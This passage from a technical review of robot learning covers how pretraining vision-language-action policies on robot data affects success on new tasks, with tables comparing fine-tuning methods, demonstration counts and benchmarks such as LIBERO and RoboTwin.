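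The team ran 1,800 trials on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. On the real robots, each policy had 50 trials per task and condition. The person running a trial did not know which policy was in control. The policies ran in random order, and an overlay on the camera image helped to put the objects in the same starting positions for each one. Other staff rechecked about 27% of the real trials and disagreed with the recorded outcome in 2.3% of them. The data for the journal version have been on the public repository Dryad since April 2026 and include the outcome of every trial in the main comparisons, so others can recompute the statistics.

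#### Tasks in the pretraining data

A task counted as "seen" if the pretraining data included demonstrations of it. The evaluation covered 16 seen tasks in simulation and three on real robots. In both settings, policies that were pretrained and then fine-tuned did better than single-task policies when averaged over tasks.

The advantage was larger under distribution shift, which in simulation meant new lighting, textures and camera positions. Pretraining gave a statistically significant advantage on 3 of the 16 simulated tasks in normal conditions and on 10 of 16 in shifted ones. On the real robots, the team changed either the objects or the robot station, and the advantage was significant in 2 of 5 comparisons, compared with 2 of 3 in normal conditions.

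Two of the real tasks suggest how much the number of demonstrations matters:

| Task | Demonstrations | From scratch | Pretrained only | Pretrained and fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a kiwi in the centre of the table | 49 | 44% | 20% | 82% |
| Turn a mug right side up | 490 | 84% | 56% | 88% |

Pretraining with fine-tuning nearly doubled success on the task with 49 demonstrations and hardly changed it on the one with 490. The formula predicts this difference, but the tasks also differ in other ways, and the mug policy trained from scratch had less room to improve.

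Without fine-tuning, the pretrained policies did about as well on average as single-task policies in simulation, but worse on the real robots in normal conditions. They often did a different task from the one in the instruction. According to the project's web page, the mixed results are partly due to the difficulty of steering the model with instructions, and there are early signs that larger vision-language-action models do better. The single network had learned many tasks but needed fine-tuning to do each one reliably.

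#### Tasks outside the pretraining data

"Unseen" here means that the pretraining data had no demonstrations of the task. The policies were later trained on demonstrations of it, so these are not zero-shot tests. The team did not expect a pretrained policy to complete such tasks without fine-tuning, and compared single-task policies only with fine-tuned ones.

Three of the unseen tasks were simple, such as moving an avocado from a bowl to a bin, and took place in simulated scenes that also appeared in the pretraining data. Five more had many steps and took place in a new simulated kitchen. The remaining five were long tasks on real robots. In one, which can take three minutes, the robot cores an apple, cuts it in half, slices one half, wipes the knife and puts it back in its sheath. The others were fitting a brake rotor to a bicycle wheel, setting a breakfast tray, clearing a kitchen counter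 and cleaning a litter box. Each of the five real-robot tasks had between 229 and 533 demonstrations.

The table gives the number of tasks on which pretraining had a statistically significant advantage. Task completion is the share of milestones reached. The team did not use this measure for the simple tasks.

| Unseen tasks | Conditions | Better success rate | Better task completion |
|---|---|---|---|
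| Simple, simulated | Normal | 2 of 3 | – |
| Simple, simulated | Shifted | 3 of 3 | – |
| Long, simulated | Normal | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Long, simulated | Shifted | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Long, real robot | Normal | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Averaged over tasks, the pretrained policy's advantage was significant in every setting and on both measures. Success rates on the long tasks were low, so the milestones distinguish the policies better. On the breakfast task, the single-task policy failed all 50 trials, while the pretrained one sometimes finished. On the apple and bicycle tasks, the pretrained policy always completed at least part of the task, while the single-task policy sometimes completed none of it.

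The TRI team then repeated the fine-tuning with 15% and 50% of the demonstrations. Interpolating between the results for the five long simulated tasks, the team estimates that a pretrained policy needs less than 30% of the data (about 120 of each task's 392 demonstrations) to match one trained from scratch. On the real breakfast task, a pretrained policy with 15% of the demonstrations, or about 34, reached more milestones than the single-task policy did with all 229. Overall, the team estimates that pretraining reduces the number of demonstrations needed by a factor of three to five.

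That is far less than the saving in the worked example, where 50 demonstrations were as effective as 3,300. The real tasks probably require more task-specific learning than a small head could hold. Fitting a brake rotor, for instance, involves a tool and a locking ring that few other tasks would prepare a robot for. Calling these policies general would also be an overstatement. Lin, Arora and colleagues, in *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies*, a follow-up from the same institute, write that the available robot data still cover too little for such models to generalise widely.

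#### How much pretraining data?

The team also pretrained models on a quarter, half and all of its own tasks, and on all of them plus the public data, then fine-tuned each model on the five long simulated tasks. With 15% of the target demonstrations, task completion rose with each addition of pretraining data, from none to the full mixture, and all the differences were significant. Adding the public data helped even though it came from other laboratories and mostly from other robots.

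The amount of pretraining data mattered less when there were many demonstrations of the target task. The formula for a frozen encoder does not predict this, because C/(NT) does not depend on the number of target demonstrations. But the TRI team fine-tuned both the image encoder and the part that produces actions, so target demonstrations could correct errors left by pretraining. The team saw no sudden jump in performance at any amount of pretraining data.

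#### Exceptions and an error in the code

Pretraining significantly lowered success on one seen simulated task in each condition. In normal conditions, the task was turning a cup upside down. The fine-tuned policy often never left its starting pose and succeeded in 33.5% of episodes, while the single-task policy succeeded in 68.5%. In shifted conditions, the task was stacking plates, and the team found no systematic cause for the drop.

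The policies probably hesitated because they copied the start of some demonstrations, where the robot stood still because the operator was slow to begin or the control software was still loading. These idle frames made up 11.7% of the simulated data but only 3.3% of the real data, and the policies did not hesitate in this way on the real robots.

Removing the idle frames from the pretraining data got the robot moving, but the pretrained policy then did the wrong task more often. The team's explanation is that the scene is most ambiguous before the robot moves, so the idle frames had forced the policy to use the instruction. For its main simulated results, the team therefore kept the idle frames for pretraining but removed them for fine-tuning and single-task training.

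The team also discovered a mistake in its code after the trials. Before training, the software rescales each movement x using the 2nd and 98th percentiles of movements in the same data source, x₂ and x₉₈:

y = 2(x − x₂)/(x₉₈ − x₂) − 1

It then limits y to the range from −1.5 to 1.5. During pretraining, the software rescaled some examples with the percentiles of a different source. Suppose one source has percentiles of −2 and 2 cm and another has −10 and 10 cm. A movement of 1 cm becomes 0.5 on the first scale and 0.1 on the second. A policy that learned the incorrect value of 0.1 would move the first robot only 2 mm instead of 1 cm.

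Repeating the real trials would have cost too much, so the team retrained the model with the correct scaling and tested it in simulation, without fine-tuning, on the 16 seen tasks. There was little difference in normal conditions, but in shifted conditions the corrected model did better on four tasks and on average. The published results may therefore understate the benefit of pretraining, but the team did not measure how the error affected fine-tuned policies on unseen tasks.

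### Thousands of hours on one robot

Much of the TRI team's pretraining data came from other laboratories' robots. For *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026), Allshire, Singh and colleagues instead collected 3,553 hours of demonstrations on two-armed robots of a single design, which cost about $8,000 each. Their public dataset, ABC-130K, has 134,806 episodes of 195 tasks, from packing bags to folding paper planes.

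To test pretraining, they trained policies for four tasks that need precise movements: taking credit cards out of a wallet, sorting LEGO bricks by colour, putting a pen into its cap and unscrewing a bottle cap. For each task, they compared no robot pretraining, pretraining on ABC-130K, and pretraining on an internal collection of 7,000 hours. On all four tasks, policies with more hours of pretraining did better.

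This is limited evidence about new tasks, because ABC-130K includes demonstrations of taking cards out of wallets, sorting LEGO bricks and putting pens into caps. For at least three of the four tasks, the pretrained policies had therefore already been trained on the target task, and the experiment can't separate the benefit of related tasks from that of more demonstrations of the same task. The researchers also picked the best of several checkpoints by watching the robot, which leaves more room for judgement than the TRI team's blind trials.

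Folding a cardboard box was harder. The pretrained policy never succeeded on the real robot, and fine-tuning on ten more hours of demonstrations, recorded under a stricter procedure, raised performance to only 24%. The policy seemed to have learned the general task but could not make the small corrections it required. Allshire and colleagues then used a form of DAgger in which a person takes over whenever the robot struggles. Each round added about 1 to 1.5 hours of data and improved the policy.

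The original demonstrations were recorded inside a white enclosure, while the corrections came from a robot without one. Training on the corrections alone made the policy worse, partly because it could use the background as a shortcut to tell the two kinds of data apart. Including the rest of each corrected episode worked better.

### Pretraining in simulation

Robot hands with many fingers are expensive and fragile, which makes real demonstrations slow to collect. Kamat, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Visual Dexterity in Simulation*, had five people control a pair of simulated hands through a virtual-reality headset. In one week they recorded 75 hours of demonstrations with dishes, mugs, bottles, cups, letter blocks and Jenga bricks. During training, the software varied the colours and textures so that the policy would depend less on how the simulation looked.

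The researchers then fine-tuned the policy on one to two hours of real demonstrations for each of five tasks. They compared it with the same network trained only on those demonstrations. Both versions use a frozen encoder pretrained on images. The table gives average task progress over 20 real trials per task.

| Task | From scratch | Pretrained in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Putting plates in a rack | 66.9% | 80.6% |
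| Hanging a mug | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Moving a Jenga block | 65.0% | 85.0% |
| Stacking cups | 35.0% | 55.6% |
| Throwing bottles into a bin | 47.5% | 68.8% |

The average gain is 18 percentage points. The real objects were similar but not identical to the simulated ones, and each real task had a matching simulated scene. The result therefore shows that skills can carry over from simulation to a real robot, but it gives much less evidence about whether they carry over to a different kind of task.

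The gain also depended heavily on the design of the policy. Kamat and colleagues varied how much recent history the policy receives and how many actions it outputs at once. At 30 steps per second, 32 steps take about one second. The averages below are calculated from their results for the five tasks.

| History | Action chunk | From scratch | Pretrained in simulation | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
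| 1 step | 8 actions | 10.9% | 13.4% | 2.5 |
| 1 step | 32 actions | 33.3% | 34.0% | 0.7 |
| 32 steps | 8 actions | 58.9% | 76.7% | 17.8 |
| 32 steps | 32 actions | 46.9% | 49.3% | 2.4 |

Pretraining made almost no difference with a single observation and a one-second chunk, a common design for vision-language-action models. One possible reason is that these policies receive no instruction, although the simulated episodes had many different goals. A policy that receives only the current image then faces the hidden-task problem that Brandfonbrener and colleagues described, while a policy that also receives recent movements could infer the operator's goal from them. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the policy with the same history and longer chunks gained only 2.4 points.

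## What decides how much pretraining helps

The Toyota Research Institute estimates that robot pretraining cuts the number of demonstrations a new task needs by a factor of three to five, but this estimate comes from one model design and one set of tasks. In other experiments, the benefit ranges from very large to none, and some robot pretraining makes a policy worse. The result depends on the number of target-task demonstrations, the difficulty of the test, how closely the pretraining data match the task, and the pretraining and fine-tuning methods. Unless stated otherwise, the policies below were trained on demonstrations of the target task, so the results are not zero-shot.

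### The number of demonstrations

*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) compares four policies on one task, using an SO-101, a small arm whose parts cost a few hundred dollars. The arm has 30 seconds to pick up a green ball and put it in a basket while ignoring two red balls. Cowling trained each policy on sets of 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 demonstrations, with each smaller set contained in the larger ones, and tested all the trained policies on the same ten arrangements of the balls.

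ACT and Diffusion Policy were not pretrained on robot data, although their image encoders started from ImageNet weights. SmolVLA and π0.5 were, and Cowling fine-tuned only their action experts. The table gives successes and attempts.

| Policy | Robot pretraining | 12 demonstrations | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | No | 1 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 18 of 40 | 37 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
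| Diffusion Policy | No | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 25 of 50 | 6 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| SmolVLA | Yes | 2 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 21 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| π0.5 | Yes | 16 of 40 | 28 of 40 | 27 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 29 of 40 |

π0.5 was far ahead of ACT with 12 or 25 demonstrations and then levelled off at around 70%. ACT overtook it at 100, but the 18-point difference there could be chance (p = 0.07), as could the 15-point difference at 200. The pretrained policy therefore had a large advantage when demonstrations were scarce and no measurable advantage when they were plentiful.

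With 12 demonstrations, π0.5 got its gripper to the ball in 27 of 40 attempts, and ACT in 6 of 60. ACT's failures came later in the task as the number of demonstrations grew. With 25 or 50, it usually reached the ball but often lost its grip. With 100, it reached the ball in 59 of 60 attempts and usually delivered it. π0.5 reached the ball in almost every attempt with 25 or more demonstrations, but it continued to drop the ball or knock it away.

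Robot pretraining alone doesn't guarantee this early advantage. SmolVLA was pretrained on robot data, but its arm never started moving in 94 of 200 attempts. The demonstrations typically began with 2.8 seconds in which the operator had not yet moved, much like the idle frames in the Toyota study. Diffusion Policy failed to start in 106 of 110 attempts before Cowling cut these openings from its training data, and in only 15 of 150 afterwards. The table shows the results after the cut.

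#### What the SO-101 comparison leaves open

Cowling used the same number of training steps for every amount of data, so π0.5 was trained on each frame about 31 times with 12 demonstrations but less than twice with 200. Its flat results could mean that more data no longer helped, or that it needed longer training to benefit. ACT had the same limitation, though it was still trained on each frame about eight times with 200 demonstrations.

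The two policies also differ in much more than pretraining, including network size and design. Cowling tested them on different days, both in dimmer light than in the demonstrations, and the light was dimmer for π0.5 than for ACT. The experiment compares two complete systems on one task and can't show how well π0.5 would have done without its pretraining.

Cowling also measured how much the score on a ten-attempt test varies by running 12 pairs of tests, with the same trained network for both tests in a pair. The two scores differed by two successes on average, and a third of the individual arrangements had a different outcome the second time. Two such tests have to differ by about six successes before chance is an unlikely explanation.

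#### Removing the pretraining from the same model

*VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) compares two models that differ only in their starting weights. The task is to move a chess king between two squares named in the instruction, such as e4 and a5. Kripner and Straka fine-tuned π0.5 in simulation on 10,000 demonstrations produced by a program that imitates a human operator's small errors and corrections. They then repeated the training without π0.5's robot pretraining, starting from PaliGemma, the vision-language model on which π0.5 is built, with random weights in the action expert.

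The version with robot pretraining succeeded in 60.2% of attempts, and the version without it in 59.5%. Each rate comes from 1,000 attempts and has a margin of error of about three percentage points. This comparison is better evidence about cause than the one between ACT and π0.5, because the network, data and fine-tuning recipe were the same. However, it rests on one training run per version and used 10,000 demonstrations, the amount at which pretraining should help least if the shared-representation argument is right. Kripner and Straka did not repeat the comparison with 100 demonstrations, where the pretrained version succeeded in only 10% of attempts.

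In *Hi3R-VLA*, Chen, Pacaud and Schmid (2026) made a similar comparison with far fewer demonstrations. Their model combines camera images with a three-dimensional map of the scene from depth cameras. They pretrained it on 35,238 demonstrations from DROID, about 187 hours, and fine-tuned it on 24 simulated kitchen tasks for a single arm. Pretraining raised success from about 36% to 54% with five demonstrations per task, and from 72% to 79% with 50.

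The policy pretrained on robot data also did slightly better with five demonstrations per task than the policy without that pretraining did with ten, at 54.3% against 50.8%. Pretraining on robot data therefore at least halved the number of demonstrations needed to reach 50.8%. Both policies already had encoders pretrained on images, text and three-dimensional scenes, so the comparison isolates what the robot data added.

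### How hard the test is

When a policy without robot pretraining already succeeds in 95% of episodes, pretraining can add at most five percentage points. *ZERITH V2.5* (Han, Ruby and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this limit by testing the same policies on LIBERO and on the changed scenes of LIBERO-Plus. The model is built on a network that generates video. The researchers pretrained it on up to 10,000 hours of robot recordings, then trained every version for 30,000 steps on the LIBERO demonstrations.

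Without robot pretraining, the model succeeded in 94.7% of episodes on LIBERO and 57.2% on LIBERO-Plus. After 10,000 pretraining steps, the rates were 98.3% and 79.2%, and after a full pass through the data they were 99.0% and 93.7%. The pretraining after step 10,000 raised the LIBERO-Plus rate by 14.5 points but the LIBERO rate by only 0.7, so testing on LIBERO alone would have hidden most of its benefit.

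Hi3R-VLA shows a similar contrast on RoboTwin, a set of 50 simulated two-armed tasks. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the model on demonstrations in ordinary scenes, then tested it in similar scenes and in randomised ones with new backgrounds, lighting, table heights, surrounding objects and instructions. Pretraining added 3.9 points in the ordinary scenes and 17.1 in the randomised ones.

These gains look more similar when measured as the share of failures that pretraining removed. The last column of the table gives this share, calculated from the success rates.

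| Model | Test | Without robot pretraining | With | Gain (points) | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZERITH V2.5 | LIBERO | 94.7% | 99.0% | 4.3 | 80% |
| ZERITH V2.5 | LIBERO-Plus | 57.2% | 93.7% | 36.5 | 85% |
| Hi3R-VLA | RoboTwin, ordinary scenes | 86.2% | 90.1% | 3.9 | 28% |
| Hi3R-VLA | RoboTwin, randomised scenes | 33.4% | 50.5% | 17.1 | 26% |
| Hi3R-VLA | Kitchen tasks, 5 demonstrations each | 35.7% | 54.3% | 18.6 | 29% |
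| Hi3R-VLA | Kitchen tasks, 50 demonstrations each | 72.3% | 78.8% | 6.5 | 23% |

For each model, pretraining removed roughly the same share of failures in the easy test as in the hard one. The gains in points may therefore be larger on the harder tests mostly because there were more failures to remove. This may also explain part of the difference between 5 and 50 demonstrations. It can't explain the chess result, because both versions still failed in about 40% of attempts.

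The gain in points is still the better guide when deciding whether to pretrain a policy for unfamiliar rooms, because it shows how much more often the robot will work. The share of failures removed is more useful for judging whether pretraining has a special benefit under distribution shift, and by that measure there is little evidence of one from either model.

Han and colleagues ran each pretraining length only once. All the versions kept the weights of the pretrained video generator, so the comparison shows the value of adding robot data to a model that had already learned from a lot of video. The versions with more robot data also had more training in total.

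### How closely the pretraining data match

More robot data can also lower success. In *StarVLA-α*, Ye, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a simple policy from the vision-language model Qwen3-VL and a small network that outputs actions. They fine-tuned it either directly or after pretraining on one of three robot datasets, with all other settings fixed. The datasets were Open X-Embodiment, the public collection that the Toyota team also used; InternData-A1, which includes some of the same robots as RoboTwin; and demonstrations from RoboTwin's own randomised scenes.

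The table gives success rates in per cent on RoboTwin and on 24 simulated humanoid tasks. For RoboTwin, all policies trained on 50 demonstrations per task from ordinary scenes, and in two of the columns they also trained on demonstrations from randomised scenes.

| Robot pretraining | RoboTwin, 50 per task | RoboTwin, 100 randomised added | RoboTwin, 500 randomised added | Humanoid, 10 per task | Humanoid, 100 per task | Humanoid, 1,000 per task |
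|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 78.5 | 88.2 | 9.8 | 39.4 | 53.8 |
| Open X-Embodiment | 30.2 | 40.6 | 83.6 | 1.2 | 17.7 | 27.8 |
| InternData-A1 | 63.6 | 80.4 | 88.6 | 2.8 | 27.6 | 35.4 |
| RoboTwin, randomised | 79.7 | 84.1 | 88.8 | 2.2 | 27.3 | 33.3 |

Pretraining on Open X-Embodiment lowered success in every column. Pretraining on either of the two datasets closer to RoboTwin raised success on RoboTwin, especially when there were few demonstrations, but lowered it on the humanoid tasks. With 500 randomised demonstrations per task, pretraining on RoboTwin data made almost no difference, probably because the pretraining data and the demonstrations were much the same.

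The losses on the humanoid tasks are surprisingly large, since fine-tuning on 1,000 demonstrations per task ought to be able to correct poor features from unsuitable pretraining. The data mismatch may not be the only cause. When Lin, Huang and colleagues added robot pretraining to the same kind of vision-language model, success on 24 simulated humanoid tasks rose from 49.5% to 54.0%. Their dataset and training recipe were different, and either could explain the opposite result.

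The public data also helped in the Toyota study, where they made up only part of each training batch and about half of the batch came from the team's own robots. This mixture may have kept the model from adapting too closely to other laboratories' robots. Ye and colleagues found that pretraining on Open X-Embodiment alone hurt the model they tested, but the data might still help in a mixture like Toyota's, which they did not test.

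#### The training objective

How the model learns from mismatched data also matters. In *VLAFlow*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained four versions of one model on about 5,000 hours of mixed robot data. The first learned only to predict actions. The second also learned to describe the movement in words, the third also learned to predict features of future camera images, and the fourth learned all three.

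When pretraining updated all its weights, the first version could do worse on tasks far from the pretraining data than a model with no robot pretraining. The version with both extra objectives gave the most stable results across three benchmarks. To explain this, Xia and colleagues suggest that robots with different bodies need different commands for the same movement, while a description such as "move left" or the resulting change in the image stays much the same. The four versions shared their data and basic design, so the comparison is good evidence that the objective affected the results, but less direct evidence for this explanation.

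#### Similar robots and identical tasks

Chen and colleagues suggest that Hi3R-VLA gained most where the robot resembled the one in DROID. Pretraining added 6.5 points on the kitchen tasks, which use the same arm as DROID, 3.9 points on RoboTwin's two-armed robot, and 2.2 points on a benchmark with many-fingered hands. But it removed a smaller share of failures on the kitchen tasks (23%) than on RoboTwin (28%). With the hands it removed only 9%, and the gain was about as large as the variation between tests of the same policy with different random seeds. The benchmarks also differ in their tasks, so the robot's body may not be what caused the differences in gain.

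In the chess study, Kripner and Straka tested pretraining on the target task itself in simulation, the closest match of all. They fine-tuned two policies on human demonstrations with a real SO-101 arm. One started from the published π0.5 model, whose pretraining did not include this arm, and the other from their π0.5 policy trained on 10,000 simulated chess moves.

With 32 real demonstrations, the policy that had also trained on simulated demonstrations succeeded in 7 of 25 attempts, while the policy without them never gripped the king. With 128, the policy with simulated training succeeded 18 times (Wilson interval 52 to 86%) and the other twice (2 to 25%). With 256, they succeeded 14 to 17 times and 5 to 10 times respectively, depending on the length of training. Both policies had π0.5's general robot pretraining, so the simulated demonstrations evidently added something that this pretraining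 had not. However, they showed the same task as the test, which makes this transfer easier than learning from related tasks.

Broad data can still help when the test is broad, as π0.5's results in unseen homes showed. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that web data helped π0.5 mainly with objects that were not in the robot data, and had no statistically significant effect on overall task success. It also reports that another model, LingBot-VLA, improved steadily on later tasks as its pretraining grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours.

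### The pretraining recipe

Two models that perform equally well with many demonstrations can have very different success rates with few. In *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?*, Chand and Villa Floran (2026) fine-tuned π0, its successor π0.5 and four versions of GR00T on LIBERO. Each demonstration budget in the table is the total for a suite's ten tasks, so 50 demonstrations means an average of five per task. The last column gives results with all 432 LIBERO-Spatial demonstrations. Success rates are percentages.

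| Model | Spatial, 50 demonstrations | Object, 50 | Goal, 50 | Long, 100 | Spatial, 432 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 63.0 | 44.5 | 42.8 | 49.8 | 97.7 |
| π0.5 | 94.2 | 86.2 | 73.8 | 86.8 | 97.2 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 73.0 | 69.5 | 51.2 | 50.0 | 98.8 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 30.8 | 40.2 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 97.2 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 60.5 | 59.2 | 46.0 | 52.0 | 97.2 |

On LIBERO-Spatial, the models are within two points of one another with 432 demonstrations, but with 50, π0.5 succeeds three times as often as GR00T N1.6. Chand and Villa Floran compared π0.5 with π0 by taking π0's score with a given number of demonstrations and finding the smallest tested number with which π0.5 matched it. By this measure, π0.5 needed two to five times fewer demonstrations. On LIBERO-Long, for instance, it did better with 25 than π0 did with 100.

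In the most extreme test, π0.5 had five demonstrations across ten tasks, so at least half the tasks had none. It still succeeded in 30% of episodes on LIBERO-Spatial and 24% on LIBERO-Object. Some of these successes may have been on tasks without a demonstration, but every LIBERO-Spatial task involves putting a bowl on a plate, so the demonstrations show most of the movement needed for the other tasks in that suite.

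Newer versions of GR00T did not learn more efficiently, although NVIDIA says each version has better zero-shot performance than the one before. N1.5 did better than N1.6 and N1.7 at every tested budget on three of the four suites, and the newer versions were slightly ahead only on the long tasks. A good zero-shot score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will learn quickly from a few demonstrations.

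π0 and π0.5 have essentially the same network design, so pretraining is the most likely reason for the difference between them. π0.5's pretraining added more varied robot data, web data and the prediction of intermediate goals. Chand and Villa Floran could not pretrain new versions without each of these ingredients, which would have been extremely expensive, and they describe their evidence about particular choices as correlational. All the tests were in simulation, and the reported scores are for the best checkpoint of each run.

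π0.5 is not always ahead of π0 either. On the 10,000 simulated chess demonstrations, π0 succeeded in 78% of attempts with its standard fine-tuning recipe, compared with 60% for π0.5 with Kripner and Straka's own recipe after the same number of updates.

### Freezing the vision-language model

Developers often freeze the vision-language part of a VLA during fine-tuning to save memory. Chand and Villa Floran compared this with training the whole network on all the demonstrations. The table gives the best success rates in per cent.

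| Model | Spatial, all weights | Spatial, frozen | Long, all weights | Long, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 97.7 | 74.8 | 85.0 | 29.5 |
| π0.5 | 97.2 | 74.0 | 98.0 | 47.2 |
| GR00T N1 | 84.2 | 76.5 | 68.7 | 57.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 | 89.0 | 83.5 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 97.2 | 92.8 | 88.4 | 89.0 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 97.2 | 96.8 | 89.8 | 91.0 |

Freezing halved π0.5's success on the long tasks but hardly affected the three newer GR00T versions. Chand and Villa Floran relate this to how the models were pretrained. NVIDIA keeps the vision-language model largely frozen while GR00T learns from robot data, so the action part learns to work with fixed features. Physical Intelligence trains both parts together, and each may come to rely on changes in the other.

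The experiment shows that freezing caused the drop in each model, because the rest of its fine-tuning was nearly the same. It doesn't show why the two families differ. They have different designs and pretraining data, and the newer GR00T versions have larger action parts. With the vision-language model frozen, fine-tuning could still change 1.1 to 1.6 billion weights in those versions, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 billion in the π models.

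These results could also explain why π0.5 plateaued on the SO-101. Cowling froze its vision-language model, and π0.5's success rate levelled off at around 70%, close to the 74% that the frozen version reached on LIBERO-Spatial. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the tasks and robots are different. Still, it is quite possible that the pretrained model ACT caught up with would have done better if it had been fine-tuned differently. Cowling lists freezing the vision-language model as one possible cause of the plateau, along with too little training and the limits of the gripper.

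### Which weights to train

An earlier version of the SO-101 experiment almost led to a much worse conclusion about π0.5. Cowling first fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. With Cowling's settings, the correction to a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix would have 64,000 weights instead of a million, and only some of the matrices in the action expert received a correction. Training could change only 2.7 million weights, or 0.07% of the model.

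π0.5 succeeded in 4 of 110 attempts with LoRA and in 130 of 200 after Cowling trained the whole action expert instead. Both versions had the same pretrained weights, demonstrations, number of steps and learning rate. Training the whole action expert therefore raised the success rate by 61 percentage points, a larger difference than any policy except ACT showed between 12 and 200 demonstrations. Someone who tried only LoRA could have concluded that π0.5's pretraining was useless on this arm.

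However, the LoRA version's failure seems to come from this particular recipe, and the learning rate may have suited one version better than the other. In a small test with 100 demonstrations, raising the learning rate tenfold improved the LoRA version from 0 to 5 successes in 10. Training for at least twice as long at the original rate hardly helped, with one success in ten attempts across two tests.

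Other experiments show that LoRA can work well. In *On the Efficiency of LoRA Fine-Tuning for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Ferchau, Pommer and Axenie (2026) trained π0 on four assembly tasks for an industrial arm, such as inserting a bolt or pressing a bearing into a housing, with 200 demonstrations per task. Each score below is the average share of steps completed over 80 real attempts.

| What could change during fine-tuning | Average progress |
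|---|---|
| Nothing (zero-shot) | 0.00 |
| All weights | 0.76 |
| LoRA in the vision-language model and action expert, full training of the vision encoder | 0.74 |
| LoRA in all three parts | 0.43 |
| LoRA in the first two, vision encoder frozen | 0.14 |
| Action expert only | 0.15 |

LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning as long as all of the vision encoder's weights could be trained. That version still trained 496 million weights, so it is very different from Cowling's version. *Adaptive Capacity Allocation for Vision Language Action Fine-tuning* (2026) also found that LoRA could match or exceed full fine-tuning on four real tasks when the size of the corrections was chosen automatically.

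Training only the action expert worked for π0.5 on the SO-101 ball task but failed for π0 on the assembly tasks. The ball task may need less adaptation, because a soft ball doesn't need as exact a grasp as a bolt that has to fit a hole. The two models also differ in their pretraining, so the experiments can't show which difference explains the results.

### The order and length of training

The learning rate at the end of training can also affect a model's measured success. In the chess study, Kripner and Straka gradually reduced the learning rate to zero over the last 10% of training. With 10,000 demonstrations, this raised success from 29% to 60%, whereas keeping the original learning rate to the end gave 49%. A comparison that reduced the learning rate for only one of two models could therefore show a large difference unrelated to pretraining.

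The error on held-out demonstrations would not have revealed this. With 100 demonstrations, that error was lowest after about 2,000 updates, but at that point the policy never succeeded. By the end of training, the error had more than doubled, yet success had risen to 10%. The only reliable way to choose between versions of the policy was to measure how often each one succeeded when controlling the robot.

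The order of training matters too. Han and colleagues compared two ways of training ZERITH V2.5 on the LIBERO demonstrations, without any robot pretraining. One trained the model to predict video and actions together for all 30,000 steps, while the other trained it on video alone for the first 3,000. Across three designs with three training runs each, success on LIBERO-Plus was 18 to 19 points higher with the second method, about half the gain from 10,000 hours of robot data. All the versions in the pretraining comparison used the second method, so the gain from robot data was in addition to this one.

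## Learning a new task from one demonstration

Fine-tuning usually takes tens of demonstrations of the new task. Some researchers now try to use only one. They either let the robot practise afterwards or give the policy the recording as a prompt, which leaves its weights unchanged. Both approaches rely on movements the policy learned in pretraining.

### What one demonstration can tell a policy

Suppose someone guides a robot once through emptying a mug into a basin. The recording shows one mug in one starting position, so it is equally consistent with a policy that reaches for the mug and one that always reaches 30 cm along the table. A network with no earlier training has only this recording to learn from, so at best it will repeat the recorded path.

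A pretrained policy that can already grip and tilt containers has an easier problem, because it only has to work out which of its movements the person wants. Suppose it knows 1,000 movements, all equally likely at first, and the right one makes each demonstrated action 10% more probable than any of the others does. If the steps are independent, the probability of the right movement after 100 steps is:

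1.1¹⁰⁰ / (1.1¹⁰⁰ + 999) ≈ 0.93

In a real recording, each action closely resembles the last, so the steps are not independent and carry less information than this. A few seconds can still be enough to choose among many known movements. But if the task requires tilting a container and none of the 1,000 movements does so, the same calculation selects the nearest movement, which is wrong.

### One-shot imitation and meta-learning

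In *One-Shot Imitation Learning* (2017), Duan, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a network to learn a new task from one demonstration. The policy π(a | o, d) takes a whole demonstration d as input, along with the current observation o. The training data contain many tasks, with several demonstrations of each. At each training step, the network receives one demonstration and has to predict the actions in another demonstration of the same task. The objects start in different places in the two demonstrations, so copying the first one's movements gives a high loss. The network has to use the first demonstration to identify the task instead. For a new task, the user supplies one demonstration and the weights stay fixed.

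Finn, Yu and colleagues, in *One-Shot Visual Imitation Learning via Meta-Learning* (2017), let the demonstration change the weights. If θ stands for the initial weights, L for the cloning loss and α for the size of a training step, one step on demonstration d₁ gives new weights θ′:

θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ, d₁)

Meta-learning then adjusts the initial weights θ to make L(θ′, d₂) small, where d₂ is another demonstration of the same task. Doing this over many tasks is meant to produce a θ from which one step on one demonstration gives a good policy.

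Both methods need many training tasks that resemble the new one, with the data sorted by task. Neither lets the robot improve through practice after the demonstration.

### One demonstration of each LIBERO-Long task

In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2026) combine one demonstration with practice, a setting they call minimal-data adaptation. Their main tests use π0.5 and the ten LIBERO-Long tasks, such as putting two moka pots on a stove.

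They first measured how well a policy could learn from one demonstration without practice. For comparison, they trained a smaller policy whose action part started from random weights. One version received image features from ResNet encoders pretrained on ImageNet. The other received the exact position and orientation of every object and a list of the completed parts of the goal.

| Policy | Demonstrations | Average success | Tasks with any success |
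|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 0 | 0% | 0 of 10 |
| Small policy, exact object states | 1 | 0% | 0 of 10 |
| Small policy, ResNet image features | 1 | 5.2% | 3 of 10 |
| π0.5, fine-tuned | 1 | 33.5% | 10 of 10 |

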